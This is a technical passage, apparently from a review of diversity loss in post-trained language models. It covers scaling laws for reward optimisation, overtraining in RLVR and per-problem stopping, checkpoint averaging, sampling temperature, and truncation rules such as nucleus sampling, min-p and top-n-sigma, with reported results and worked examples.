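Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, revised the scaling law to include the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe as neatly. In a simplified model, where the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution, they prove that

improvement ≤ s × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

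K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, s is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of n random draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, so each extra comparison helps less than the one before.

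The bound suggests setting the KL budget in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 to log(pM), so collecting somewhat more data doesn't justify a much longer run.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained much smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and the square root of M explained 80%. The results therefore support slow, roughly logarithmic growth much more strongly than they support the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and didn't train any policies, so the results don't give a number of steps, or even a KL budget, for PPO.

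### Overtraining in RLVR

In RLVR a program checks the answers, so there is less reason to expect quality to fall late in training, but variety can still fall. For *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts per problem in each epoch and no KL penalty. The table shows the model's scores averaged over two harder tests, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench.

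| Policy | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The first five epochs lowered pass@256 by 4.5 points. The last 15 lowered it by another 4.6 and added only 0.4 points to pass@1, so stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided about half of the loss in pass@256. Success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77% over those 15 epochs, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have seen no reason to stop.

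Chen and colleagues explain the loss by looking at what an update can still achieve. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k × (1 − p)^(k−1)

At k = 256, the rate at which pass@k rises with p is 256 when p is zero and about 20 when p is 1%. When p is 1/8, the rate is less than a trillionth, because pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. If the policy gets just one of its eight attempts right, further training on that problem usually won't raise pass@256. The update still makes the sampled correct answers more likely and others less likely, and this concentration can carry over to problems that the policy rarely solves.

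A problem solved once in eight attempts may have a success rate p below 1/8. A problem with a 0.5% success rate produces at least one correct answer in eight attempts about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is 72%. But most problems with at least one success are much easier than that, and they make up a growing part of training. The share of problems that the policy solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64% during the run.

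Chen and colleagues tested the explanation by training only on problems with a given number of successes in eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both harder tests. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and by more as the number of successes increased. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because many other things also change between epoch 5 and epoch 20.

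This analysis supports removing problems the policy has mastered, as DAPO's dynamic sampling does, but dynamic sampling also removes the unsolved problems that could still raise pass@256.

### Stopping problem by problem

Ending the whole run at epoch 5 stops training on the unsolved problems too. Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), Chen and colleagues' own method, stops training on each problem separately. For every problem in a batch, it does the following:

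1. Sample n answers and count the correct ones, m.
2. Estimate the range of plausible values for p, treating all values as equally likely before seeing the count.
3. Average the rate k × (1 − p)^(k−1) over that range. The result is the problem's weight:

   u(m) = k × Π (n − m + j) / (n + 1 + j), with j running from 1 to k − 1

4. Skip the problem if its weight is below 1% of the total over all possible counts. Otherwise, multiply its update by the weight.

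In the main experiments, n is 8 and k is 16, which gives weights of 6.0 for a problem with no correct answers, 2.1 for one, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three. Training stops for a problem with four or more correct answers. The code counts again each time the problem comes up, so training resumes on a problem that the policy has started to get wrong.

When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the policy can only learn to avoid those answers. BBG therefore needs a training algorithm that still updates the policy in this case, and plain GRPO does not. Chen and colleagues combined BBG with W-RF, a simple policy gradient method that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones. The table compares BBG with W-RF runs of different lengths. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

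| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 10 epochs | 75.6 / 96.0 | 37.3 / 74.9 | 37.6 / 78.3 | 10.2 / 56.7 |
| W-RF, 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

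Compared with training W-RF for 20 epochs, stopping after five raised pass@256 by 1.5 to 3.7 points on the first three tests but lowered pass@1 by 2.2 to 2.9 points. BBG matched or beat the five-epoch run on every score in the table, and its pass@256 was never below the base model's. However, its pass@1 was lower than that of the 20-epoch W-RF run on three of the four tests.

Small gaps in this table mean little. The paper reports the full W-RF run twice, with scores that differ by up to about a point, and the ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems out of 30. All the runs used one 7B model and one training set. Pass@256 is an indirect measure of variety, since Lee and colleagues found that pass@k can rise while the number of methods falls. BBG may preserve different methods on the problems it leaves alone, but checking that would require counting the methods.

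### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

A developer who has saved checkpoints can also partly undo later training. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, studied this mainly for SFT on mathematics, using two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Over ten epochs, pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. Gemma's solutions to a given problem also became more alike in their final answers, meaning and sequence of arithmetic steps.

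Stopping at the peak of pass@k would give up some pass@1. Dang and colleagues instead took the plain average of every weight in two checkpoints, a variant of a technique called WiSE-FT:

new weights = ½ × weights after one epoch + ½ × weights of a later checkpoint

The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH-500, the averaged Gemma model also did 5% to 7% better than the last checkpoint when majority voting or a reward model chose among many attempts.

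Their analysis separates two ways to improve pass@k. Let f be the policy's average failure rate on a single attempt, and v the variance of that rate across problems. Then

average pass@k ≤ 1 − (f² + v)^(k/2)

At k = 2, the two sides are equal. If a model fails 40% of the time on every problem, the variance v in failure rate across problems is zero and pass@2 is 84%. If it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, the mean failure rate f is still 40%, but v is 0.24 and pass@2 is only 60%. Longer SFT lowered f but raised v, as more problems moved towards always right or always wrong. Stopping early keeps v low but leaves f high, whereas averaging lowered both.

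It isn't clear why averaging works so well. If averaging the weights acted like averaging the logits, combining an early checkpoint that favours one answer 3 to 1 with a late one that favours it 48 to 1 would produce a model that favours it 12 to 1. That would explain why the model recovers variety, but not why it is more accurate than either checkpoint. Perhaps the two checkpoints make partly different mistakes, which cancel out in the average.

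The averaged model was also a better starting point for GRPO, reaching a higher pass@1 with less training data than either the last SFT checkpoint or an earlier one with the best pass@4. Averaging could therefore help with diversity lost before reinforcement learning starts, which stopping reinforcement learning early cannot prevent.

Dang and colleagues found a smaller effect in a larger test, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on 114,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Pass@16 and pass@32 on the 2024 AIME improved more slowly after a while but never fell. Averaging the checkpoints from the third and last epochs still improved both pass@1 and pass@k. They averaged only SFT checkpoints, so the results don't show whether averaging would undo a decline caused by RLHF or RLVR. Averaging also requires the early checkpoint, which most developers don't publish.

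### What the stopping signals miss

The usual measure of quality compares one answer at a time with a reference, so it can keep rising even as the answers to each prompt become identical. Stopping when quality peaks may protect against a flawed reward model, but the peak may come long after most of the variety has gone. In the RLVR run, pass@1 levelled off at around epoch 5, by which point half of the loss in pass@256 had occurred.

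A policy can collapse while staying within a KL budget, just as it can while meeting a KL target. An average over prompts can also obscure complete collapse on some of them. Detecting the loss of diversity requires sampling several answers to the same prompt, so each checkpoint takes more compute to test. For mathematics, pass@k at a large k is a workable signal. For stories or advice, the developer needs one of the diversity measures, all of which have flaws.

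Stopping early also assumes that variety declines gradually enough to catch, which wasn't so in the one-sided SFT runs by Dierking and colleagues.

Nor can stopping reinforcement learning early recover what SFT has already removed, which for Olmo 3's Think model was most of the variety.

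## Raising the sampling temperature

Raising the temperature needs neither a training run nor a saved checkpoint. The sampler divides every logit by a number T before applying the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Sampling at temperature T divides the gap between any two logits by T, which raises the odds between the two tokens to the power 1/T and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the odds of "river" over "thief" are 9 to 1 at T = 1, they become 3 to 1 at T = 2 and 81 to 1 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. As T grows, sampling approaches a draw in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely.

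Some collapsed models have output distributions too sharp for a moderate temperature to make much difference. Jang and colleagues found a logit gap of 14 in gpt-4o. With a gap that large, the odds at T = 2 are still about 1,100 to 1, and reducing them to 2 to 1 would take a temperature of about 20.

### Temperature compared with beta

Raising the temperature looks like a free substitute for training with a stronger KL penalty, since both reduce the effect of reward differences. But they lead to different policies. Applying a temperature to whole answers turns the optimum of KL-penalised training into

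π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) × exp( R(y) / (beta × T) )

Multiplying beta by T would change the reward term in the same way but leave π_ref(y) unchanged, whereas temperature also flattens the reference model's preferences. The table shows the difference for the three-answer example.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta 0.1, T = 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Beta 0.1, T = 2 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
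| Beta 0.2, T = 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Beta 0.1, very high T | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Very high beta, T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The last two rows matter most in practice. A very strong KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, which writes sensible text, whereas a very high temperature makes every answer equally likely, and nearly all of those answers are nonsense.

Flattening the reference model can also help. Changing beta doesn't affect the odds between two equally rewarded solutions, but a temperature of 2 reduces reference odds of 15:1 to 3.9:1. Soft Preference Learning trains a model towards this kind of target, and the second row of the table shows its optimum with alpha at 0.2 and beta at 0.1.

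### One token at a time

Samplers apply the temperature to each next token. This gives a different result from applying it to whole answers, which samplers can't do because it would require adding up the probabilities of every possible answer.

Suppose a model opens half its metaphors with "Time is" and always continues "a river". It opens the other half with "Time feels like", followed by one of 100 equally likely endings. Applying a temperature of 2 to the probabilities of whole answers would cut the share of "Time is a river" from 50% to 9%, because it lowers one large probability and raises a hundred small ones. Applying the same temperature token by token leaves that share at 50%, because the two openings are already equally likely and the sampler chooses between them without accounting for how many endings follow each.

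Raising the temperature token by token also makes bad tokens more likely, and there are many of them. Suppose a model gives "river" a probability of 89.9% and "thief" 10%, and splits the remaining 0.1% evenly among 50,000 tokens that make no sense in the sentence.

| Temperature | River | Thief | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 84.6% | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 61.5% | 14.2% | 24.3% |
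| 2 | 11.4% | 3.8% | 84.8% |

As the temperature rises, the probability of "thief" increases slightly, then falls as nonsense tokens take a larger share. The risk of nonsense accumulates over a long answer. If every token in a 200-token answer carried the same risk, 82% of answers would contain no nonsense at T = 1, but only 3% at T = 1.2. Real models tolerate higher temperatures than this because their tail probability is spread less evenly and some of the tail tokens are usable.

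A single bad token can also spoil everything after it, because the model continues from what it has already written. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, give the example of a word problem about sports gear in which Llama-3.1-8B had to fill in the price of a pair of cleats. It reached the correct total of 115 when it wrote its most likely token, 20, but when it wrote 30, the rest of its working followed from the wrong price and it answered 105.

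### Why more heat often fails to widen coverage

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, analyse this trade-off using precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under some target distribution, such as human writing. Recall is the share of the target distribution that the model covers. Unlike entropy, recall does not increase when a model produces nonsense.

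A softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so strictly speaking every model covers everything. The useful definitions therefore compare amounts of probability. With P as the target, Q as the model and λ as a positive number,

precision = Σ min( λ × P(y), Q(y) )

recall = Σ min( P(y), Q(y) / λ )

A large λ suits precision and a small one suits recall. At λ = 0.5, an answer counts in full towards recall if the model gives it at least half its target probability. In the metaphor example, if the target is an even split between "river" and "thief", recall rises from 0.70 at T = 1 to 0.78 at T = 1.5, then falls to 0.30 at T = 2.

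Verine and colleagues prove a limit on precision. For an answer of L tokens,

precision ≤ (acceptable answers / V^L) × exp(Z × L / T)

V is the vocabulary size and Z is the largest gap between any two of the model's logits. The limit on recall is the same expression divided by λ. As T rises, the exponential approaches 1 and the limit on precision approaches the tiny share of all possible strings that are acceptable. At moderate temperatures the limit is above 1, so it doesn't constrain precision. In the metaphor example it falls below 1 at about T = 1.7. At T = 2 it caps precision at 27%, while the actual share of sensible answers is 15%.

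The analysis of the moderate range uses a simplified model with two flaws. At one position it gives too little probability to some acceptable tokens, and at another it gives some probability to unacceptable ones. Raising the temperature reduces the first flaw but worsens the second. Recall therefore tends to rise to a peak and then decline, and it must eventually decline if acceptable tokens are a small part of the vocabulary. That condition seems realistic. On CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, the most likely tokens, which together held up to 90% of a strong model's probability, made up about 0.03% of the vocabulary on average. On WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts, they made up about 4%.

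The experiments matched the theory in the case where it was simplest, a model trained to write multiplications. That model gained recall and then lost all of it as T rose from 0.1 to 5. On the harder tasks, recall improved little or not at all before it fell, with T ranging from 0.2 to 2 on CodeContests and from 0.1 to 1.8 on WritingPrompts.

### Training for recall, then cooling

Since cooling a model reliably raises precision and heating it doesn't reliably raise recall, Verine and colleagues propose training for recall first and lowering the temperature afterwards. They change the SFT loss so that the model learns more from tokens it finds unlikely. The simplest version, c-Div, multiplies each token's usual loss by

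Q(token)^(1 − a)

When a is 1.4, a token with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 6.3, and a token with a probability of 90% gets about 1.04. Another version, TruncR, trains only on the examples to which the model currently assigns the lowest probability. A third, λ-PR, ignores tokens whose probability is already above a threshold.

The table shows results for Olmo-1B, a small base model, sampled at T = 1. The program columns come from MathQA-Python, a set of simple programming exercises. For these, the paper uses pass@1 as precision and pass@100 minus pass@1 as recall. The last column is their sum, pass@100. All scores are percentages.

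| Loss | Story precision | Story recall | Program pass@1 | Program recall | Program pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 81.4 | 8.9 | 42.0 | 36.6 | 78.6 |
| TruncR | 85.5 | 9.3 | 29.8 | 43.3 | 73.1 |
| c-Div | 54.2 | 11.9 | 30.1 | 46.1 | 76.2 |
| λ-PR | 81.3 | 12.6 | 6.4 | 48.1 | 54.5 |

On stories, λ-PR covered more of the human writing with almost no drop in precision. The programming result is much weaker than it looks from the recall column. Every new loss function lowered pass@100, and recall rose only because pass@1 fell by more. A model that solved every problem on the first attempt would have a recall of zero by this measure.

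Comparing the models at similar precision is fairer. Raising the ordinary model's temperature to T = 1.6 lowered its pass@1 to 20%, with a recall of 47%. The c-Div model at T = 1 had a pass@1 of 21% and a recall of 50%. c-Div therefore did slightly better than the higher temperature, but both methods had a lower pass@100 than the ordinary model at T = 1. Verine and colleagues also found that training was less stable with the new losses.

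### Matching the entropy is not enough

A developer might try to choose T by raising it until the model's entropy matches that of human text. The model's entropy is usually lower, even before post-training. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, took openings of three to five tokens from the training data of three families of base models and had the models write the next two to four tokens. They compared the variety of these continuations with that of the original continuations, using a version of the Vendi score that subtracts the variety of the openings.

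The original text for OLMo had about 339 effective continuations. OLMo's own output had 297 when sampled at T = 1 with no tokens removed, 287 with nucleus sampling and 219 with greedy decoding. Pythia and GPT-Neo also produced fewer effective continuations than the original text under all three methods. The fragments are very short, so the result may not hold for whole answers.

Raising the temperature can close such an entropy gap without making the text match. In the metaphor example, an even split between "river" and "thief" has an entropy of 0.69. At T = 1.2 the model's entropy is almost the same, 0.68, but "river" still has 85% of the probability. The entropies match only because the model now spreads 1.8% of the probability over 50,000 nonsense tokens.

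### Programs from a heated model

The best case for temperature comes from tasks where a program can discard the failures. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested it against a training method of their own, DRY-SFT, which has two steps:

1. Ask the model for five solutions to a problem, one after another, showing it the earlier ones each time and requesting something different.
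2. Fine-tune the model on each of the five as if it had written that solution from the bare problem.

The second step trains the model to produce by default the variety it first produced only when asked. DRY-SFT uses no reward and doesn't check whether the solutions work.

They applied it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, and tested it on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests. They measured structural diversity by comparing the syntax trees of a problem's working programs, which ignores changes such as new variable names. They also ran the original model at 12 temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0, and the middle row gives the best of these.

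| Model | Pass@100 | Structural diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original, T = 0.8 | 85.1% | 0.072 |
| Original, T = 2.6 | 91.0% | 0.175 |
| DRY-SFT, T = 0.8 | 96.0% | 0.264 |

Fithian and colleagues conclude that raising the temperature recovers some coverage but not structural diversity. However, in their figures it achieved about 54% of DRY-SFT's gain on each measure. The difference in pass@100 between the last two rows could be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. The difference in structural diversity seems less likely to be chance, because no temperature in the sweep reached DRY-SFT's level. The original model's coverage dropped steeply near T = 3.0.

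A peak at a temperature of 2.6 is surprisingly high, given how fast nonsense accumulates in the metaphor example. Post-training may have concentrated probability on so few tokens that the model rarely samples alternatives at lower temperatures. If the sweep used the same nucleus threshold of 0.95 as the study's main runs, that would also have excluded some of the least likely tokens.

Extra training alone doesn't explain DRY-SFT's gain, because the same fine-tuning raised pass@100 by only 0.7 points when the five solutions were sampled independently instead of in sequence. Memorisation doesn't explain it either, because a model trained on half the problems improved from 88.8% to 95.6% on the other half. Pass@1 fell from 75.7% to 73.5% on HumanEval+ and from 35.7% to 29.3% on DS-1000, a set of data science problems.

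### Heat on tasks with many steps

Raising the temperature did less for models that had to act over several turns. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 open base models with their post-trained versions on three sets of tasks, such as finding and buying a specified product in a simulated web shop. The post-trained models succeeded more often on a single attempt, but with 128 attempts per task, the larger base models often solved more tasks than their post-trained versions. In the web shop, the base version of Gemma 4 31B solved 87.6% of tasks at least once, and the post-trained version solved 56.0%.

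To put a number on what repeated attempts add, they define

S(K) = average over k from 1 to K − 1 of [ pass@K − pass@k ] / ( 1 − pass@1 )

The sharpening tax is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. If the base model solves each task half the time, its S(2) is 0.5. If the post-trained model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its S(2) is 0, so the tax is 0.5. At K = 128, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

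The tax can be positive even when the post-trained model solves more tasks. On the function-calling benchmark BFCL, post-training raised Gemma 4 12B's coverage from 47% to 74%, but the tax was still positive because the post-trained model needed fewer retries. Pass@128 is a better guide to lost coverage than the tax.

Oh and colleagues then raised the sampling temperature for the largest post-trained model in each of four families. They tested temperatures of 1.0 and 1.3, up from defaults of 0.4 for BFCL and 0.7 for the other two benchmarks, with a nucleus threshold of 0.95. Pass@k usually improved at larger k, but pass@1 improved in none of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and in some it clearly fell. The higher temperature didn't always give better coverage. Ministral 3 14B had a higher pass@32 at 1.0 than at 1.3 on two of the benchmarks, and results hardly changed for Gemma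 4 31B, which post-training had sharpened most.

These tests stop at half the temperature where Fithian and colleagues found their peak, so Gemma might respond to a higher temperature. But raising the temperature is riskier for an agent than for a model writing one short program, because a malformed tool call early on can ruin all the turns that follow.

### A temperature for each prompt

Since a single temperature has to serve both easy and hard prompts, Oh and colleagues also propose setting it separately for each prompt. Their method, posterior-tempered group sampling (PTGS), does this during reinforcement learning:

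1. For each training prompt, keep a running count of successes and failures, in which older attempts gradually count for less.
2. Draw an estimate s of the policy's success rate from the range that those counts make plausible.
3. Compare s with a target rate g, and sample the next group of answers at

   T = τ^h, where h = (g − s) / g if s is at most g, and h = (g − s) / (1 − g) if s is above it

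4. Update the policy on those answers as usual.

With τ at 1.5 and g at 0.5, a prompt that the policy never solves gets a temperature of 1.5, one that it solves half the time gets 1, and one that it always solves gets 0.67. Raising the temperature on a hard prompt is supposed to make an occasional success more likely, which gives training something to reinforce. The developer uses PTGS only during training, so it can limit the loss of variety but can't restore variety to a finished model.

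Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with PPO and no KL penalty on two puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake. The table shows percentages averaged over five runs. In two of the PPO rows, the temperature was the same for every training prompt.

| Training | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@128 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7 | 76.6 | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| PPO, T = 1 | 46.5 | 55.0 | 63.7 | 74.1 |
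| PPO, T = 1.5 | 57.4 | 64.4 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| PPO with PTGS | 61.1 | 69.7 | 65.0 | 80.0 |

PTGS had the best averages among the trained models on both games, though its pass@128 stayed below the starting model's. On Sokoban, a fixed temperature of 1.5 achieved most of the gain, so much of the benefit there may come from using a higher temperature, not from adapting it to each prompt. On FrozenLake, the fixed temperature lowered coverage. The margins of error range from 3 to 15 points, so the ranking is uncertain. GRPO also improved with PTGS on both games, most clearly in Sokoban coverage, which rose from 55.3% to 72.5%.

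### Short answers and recalibration

Raising the temperature should be safest when the answer is a single token from a known list, as in a survey question, because errors can't accumulate and the sampler can exclude every other token. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short descriptions of real respondents from twelve countries and had them predict each person's answer on a numbered scale. The study's score is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers, so a score of 1 means that the predictions are as spread out as the real answers.

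Two models trained with DPO on other questions from the same survey fell well short of 1. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 moved the 70-billion-parameter model from 0.50 to 0.51 and changed 3.7% of its predictions. It moved the 9-billion-parameter model from 0.62 to 0.65 and changed 7.1% of its predictions.

Ziaei concludes that temperature can't recover the lost spread. That is too strong because, as Ziaei acknowledges, the study didn't test temperatures above T = 1, which is just the model's own distribution. The result does show that the lack of spread came from the models' nearly certain predictions, not from greedy decoding. If the larger model gave every prediction the same odds, a 3.7% rate of change would mean odds of about 26 to 1 in favour of its first choice. At T = 2, those odds would fall to about 5 to 1, and about 16% of predictions would change. Finding out whether the extra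 variety resembles real disagreement would require comparing it with the respondents' answers.

There is some reason to expect a higher sampling temperature to restore diversity. If RLHF has sharpened a majority's odds as Slocum and colleagues describe, with a neutral reference model and a beta of 0.1, sampling a one-token answer at T = 10 restores the original odds exactly.

Raising the temperature can also correct a model's overconfidence, a use known as recalibration. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer to two-option questions a probability of 96% but is right only 80% of the time. A temperature of about 2.3 lowers the odds it gives that answer from 24:1 to 4:1, which matches its accuracy.

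Temperature never changes the ranking of answers, so recalibration can't help when the model ranks a wrong answer first. A single temperature also raises the probabilities for every question to the same power, so it suits a model that is equally overconfident on all questions. If the reference model favoured one answer for good reasons, raising the temperature weakens that preference too.

### Heating only the safe tokens

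For longer answers, Troshin and colleagues try to apply heat only where it does no harm. They define the sampling risk at a point in an answer as

risk = accuracy after taking the most likely token − average accuracy after sampling a token

In both cases the model finishes the answer greedily, so the risk measures only the effect of that one choice. The first measurement used 100 arithmetic problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved correctly with greedy decoding, and covered only positions where the next token was a whole number. Sampling there often turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the riskiest positions tended to have high entropy. High entropy is therefore a poor signal for raising the temperature, because it can mean either that many continuations are good or that the model doesn't know which one is right.

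Their method, selective sampling, trains a small linear classifier on the model's internal activations to tell these cases apart. To get training data, they swapped in each of the most likely next tokens at each position in a correct solution, let the model finish greedily and checked the final answer. During generation, the sampler takes the most likely token wherever the classifier predicts a high risk of error and samples at the chosen temperature elsewhere. It also uses min-p, a rule that removes tokens far less likely than the top one.

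On three sets of school mathematics problems, with 25 answers per problem, selective sampling gave a better balance between accuracy and variety than min-p alone. The advantage appeared mainly at temperatures above 0.5. The sampler switched to picking the most likely token more often at higher temperatures and on harder problems.

The measure of variety was distinct n-grams among the correct solutions, so the gain may be mostly in wording. Training the classifier also requires problems with checkable answers. A story has no final answer to show which word was a mistake, so a developer would need another way to label the risky places.

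## Nucleus sampling and other truncation rules

A truncation rule removes unlikely tokens before the sampler draws. Developers often combine truncation with a higher temperature, which would otherwise make thousands of bad tokens more likely. The best-known rule is nucleus sampling, also called top-p.

### Repetition and rambling in base models

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling to fix two opposite faults in text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model. The model continued a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text by keeping the best few partial continuations at each step (here 32), it kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. With full sampling, which draws from the model's unaltered probabilities, it drifted off topic to Bolivian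 cattle and remarks about lunch.

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" found that each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, even randomly chosen ones. The paper attributes rambling in sampled text to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each very unlikely, which together come up too often.

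Nucleus sampling cuts off that tail at every step:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least likely.
2. Keep the smallest set from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p.
3. Rescale the probabilities in that set so that they add up to 1, and draw a token.

The number of tokens in the set depends on how concentrated the model's probability distribution is, and typically ranges from one to about a thousand. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 Large and compared their perplexity with that of human text. Text from full sampling was less predictable than human writing, and text from beam search was much more predictable. Nucleus sampling came closest to the human level. It also did best on a score that combines human ratings with a statistical test of diversity.

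Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later gave a theoretical reason why cutting off the tail works. They proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution. The rule may also discard good tokens.

Truncation gives more variety than greedy decoding but less than full sampling. It removes the least likely tokens and gives their probability to the others, which can never raise the entropy of a step. In Wu and Farnia's counts for OLMo, nucleus sampling fell between greedy decoding and full sampling. Nucleus sampling was designed for models whose text varied too much in the wrong way, but a collapsed model already has too few options.

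### When only one token survives

Suppose a collapsed model gives its five possible next tokens these probabilities:

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At temperature 1 and p = 0.95, the nucleus contains only the first token, so sampling is greedy at this step. If the sampler applies a temperature of 2 before truncating, the probabilities of the first four tokens add up to just under 0.95, so the nucleus contains all five.

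If twenty steps in a row looked like this, full sampling at temperature 1 would produce the most likely sentence 44% of the time, and nucleus sampling would produce it every time. Applying a temperature of 2 before nucleus sampling would reduce that to about once in 700 attempts.

The order of temperature and truncation therefore matters. If the sampler truncates first, only one token is left and no temperature can bring back the others. Applying the temperature first can keep the others in, but it can also let in nonsense. The next table uses the earlier metaphor example, in which "river" has 89.9%, "thief" has 10%, and 50,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.1%. The sampler always applies the temperature first, and each cell gives the share of "thief", then the share of nonsense. Min-p is another truncation rule, explained below.

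| Temperature | Full sampling | Nucleus, p = 0.95 | Min-p, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% / 0.1% | 10.0% / 0% | 10.0% / 0% |
| 1.2 | 13.6% / 1.8% | 13.8% / 0% | 13.8% / 0% |
| 1.5 | 14.2% / 24.3% | 15.0% / 20.3% | 18.8% / 0% |
| 2 | 3.8% / 84.8% | 4.0% / 84.0% | 25.0% / 0% |

At a temperature of 1.2, nucleus sampling removes all the nonsense. At 1.5, the nonsense tokens together have so much probability that the nucleus includes most of them. Truncating before applying the temperature would avoid this, and would give "thief" a 25% probability at a temperature of 2 with no nonsense. This order is better when the good alternatives already pass the cut-off at temperature 1, and worse when they don't. In both orders, the extra variety comes from the temperature, and truncation mainly makes higher temperatures usable.

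Inference libraries, the software that runs finished models, may differ in whether they apply temperature or truncation first. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) consistently describes vLLM as applying temperature first, and calls this the more common practice. The paper is inconsistent about Hugging Face's Transformers library, since the main text says that it also applies temperature first, while an appendix says that it truncates first. A user can test an installation by setting p to 0.5 and the temperature to 5. Readable text would suggest that truncation comes first, and gibberish would suggest that temperature does.

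### Top-k, min-p and top-n-sigma

Top-k sampling, which predates nucleus sampling, keeps the k most likely tokens at every step. Holtzman and colleagues object that no single k suits every context. A small k makes text bland where hundreds of words would fit, and a large k lets in unsuitable words where only one or two would fit.

Min-p, the rule that Nguyen and colleagues propose, compares each token with the most likely one. It keeps token i if

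p_i ≥ p_base × p_max

where p_max is the top token's probability and p_base is usually 0.05 or 0.1. The rule can be stricter than nucleus sampling when the model is confident. In the paper's own example, the top five tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps three of them. Min-p at 0.1 sets the bar at 8% and keeps only the first.

Writing the rule in terms of logits shows how it depends on temperature. If the temperature comes first, min-p keeps a token when

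z_max − z_i ≤ T × log(1 / p_base)

With p_base at 0.1, min-p keeps a token only if its logit is within 2.3 of the top logit at temperature 1, or within 4.6 at temperature 2. In the five-token example, it keeps one token at temperature 1 and three at temperature 2. Jang and colleagues found a logit gap of 14 in gpt-4o, and with that gap min-p would keep the second token only above a temperature of about 6.

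Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, made the cut-off independent of temperature. They observed that most of a model's logits follow a bell curve, which they treat as noise, while the few useful tokens lie far above it. Their rule, top-n-sigma, keeps a token when

z_max − z_i ≤ n × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of all the logits in the vocabulary. Dividing every logit by T shrinks both sides equally, so the same tokens survive at any temperature. Top-k has this property too, but top-n-sigma can keep more tokens at one step than at another.

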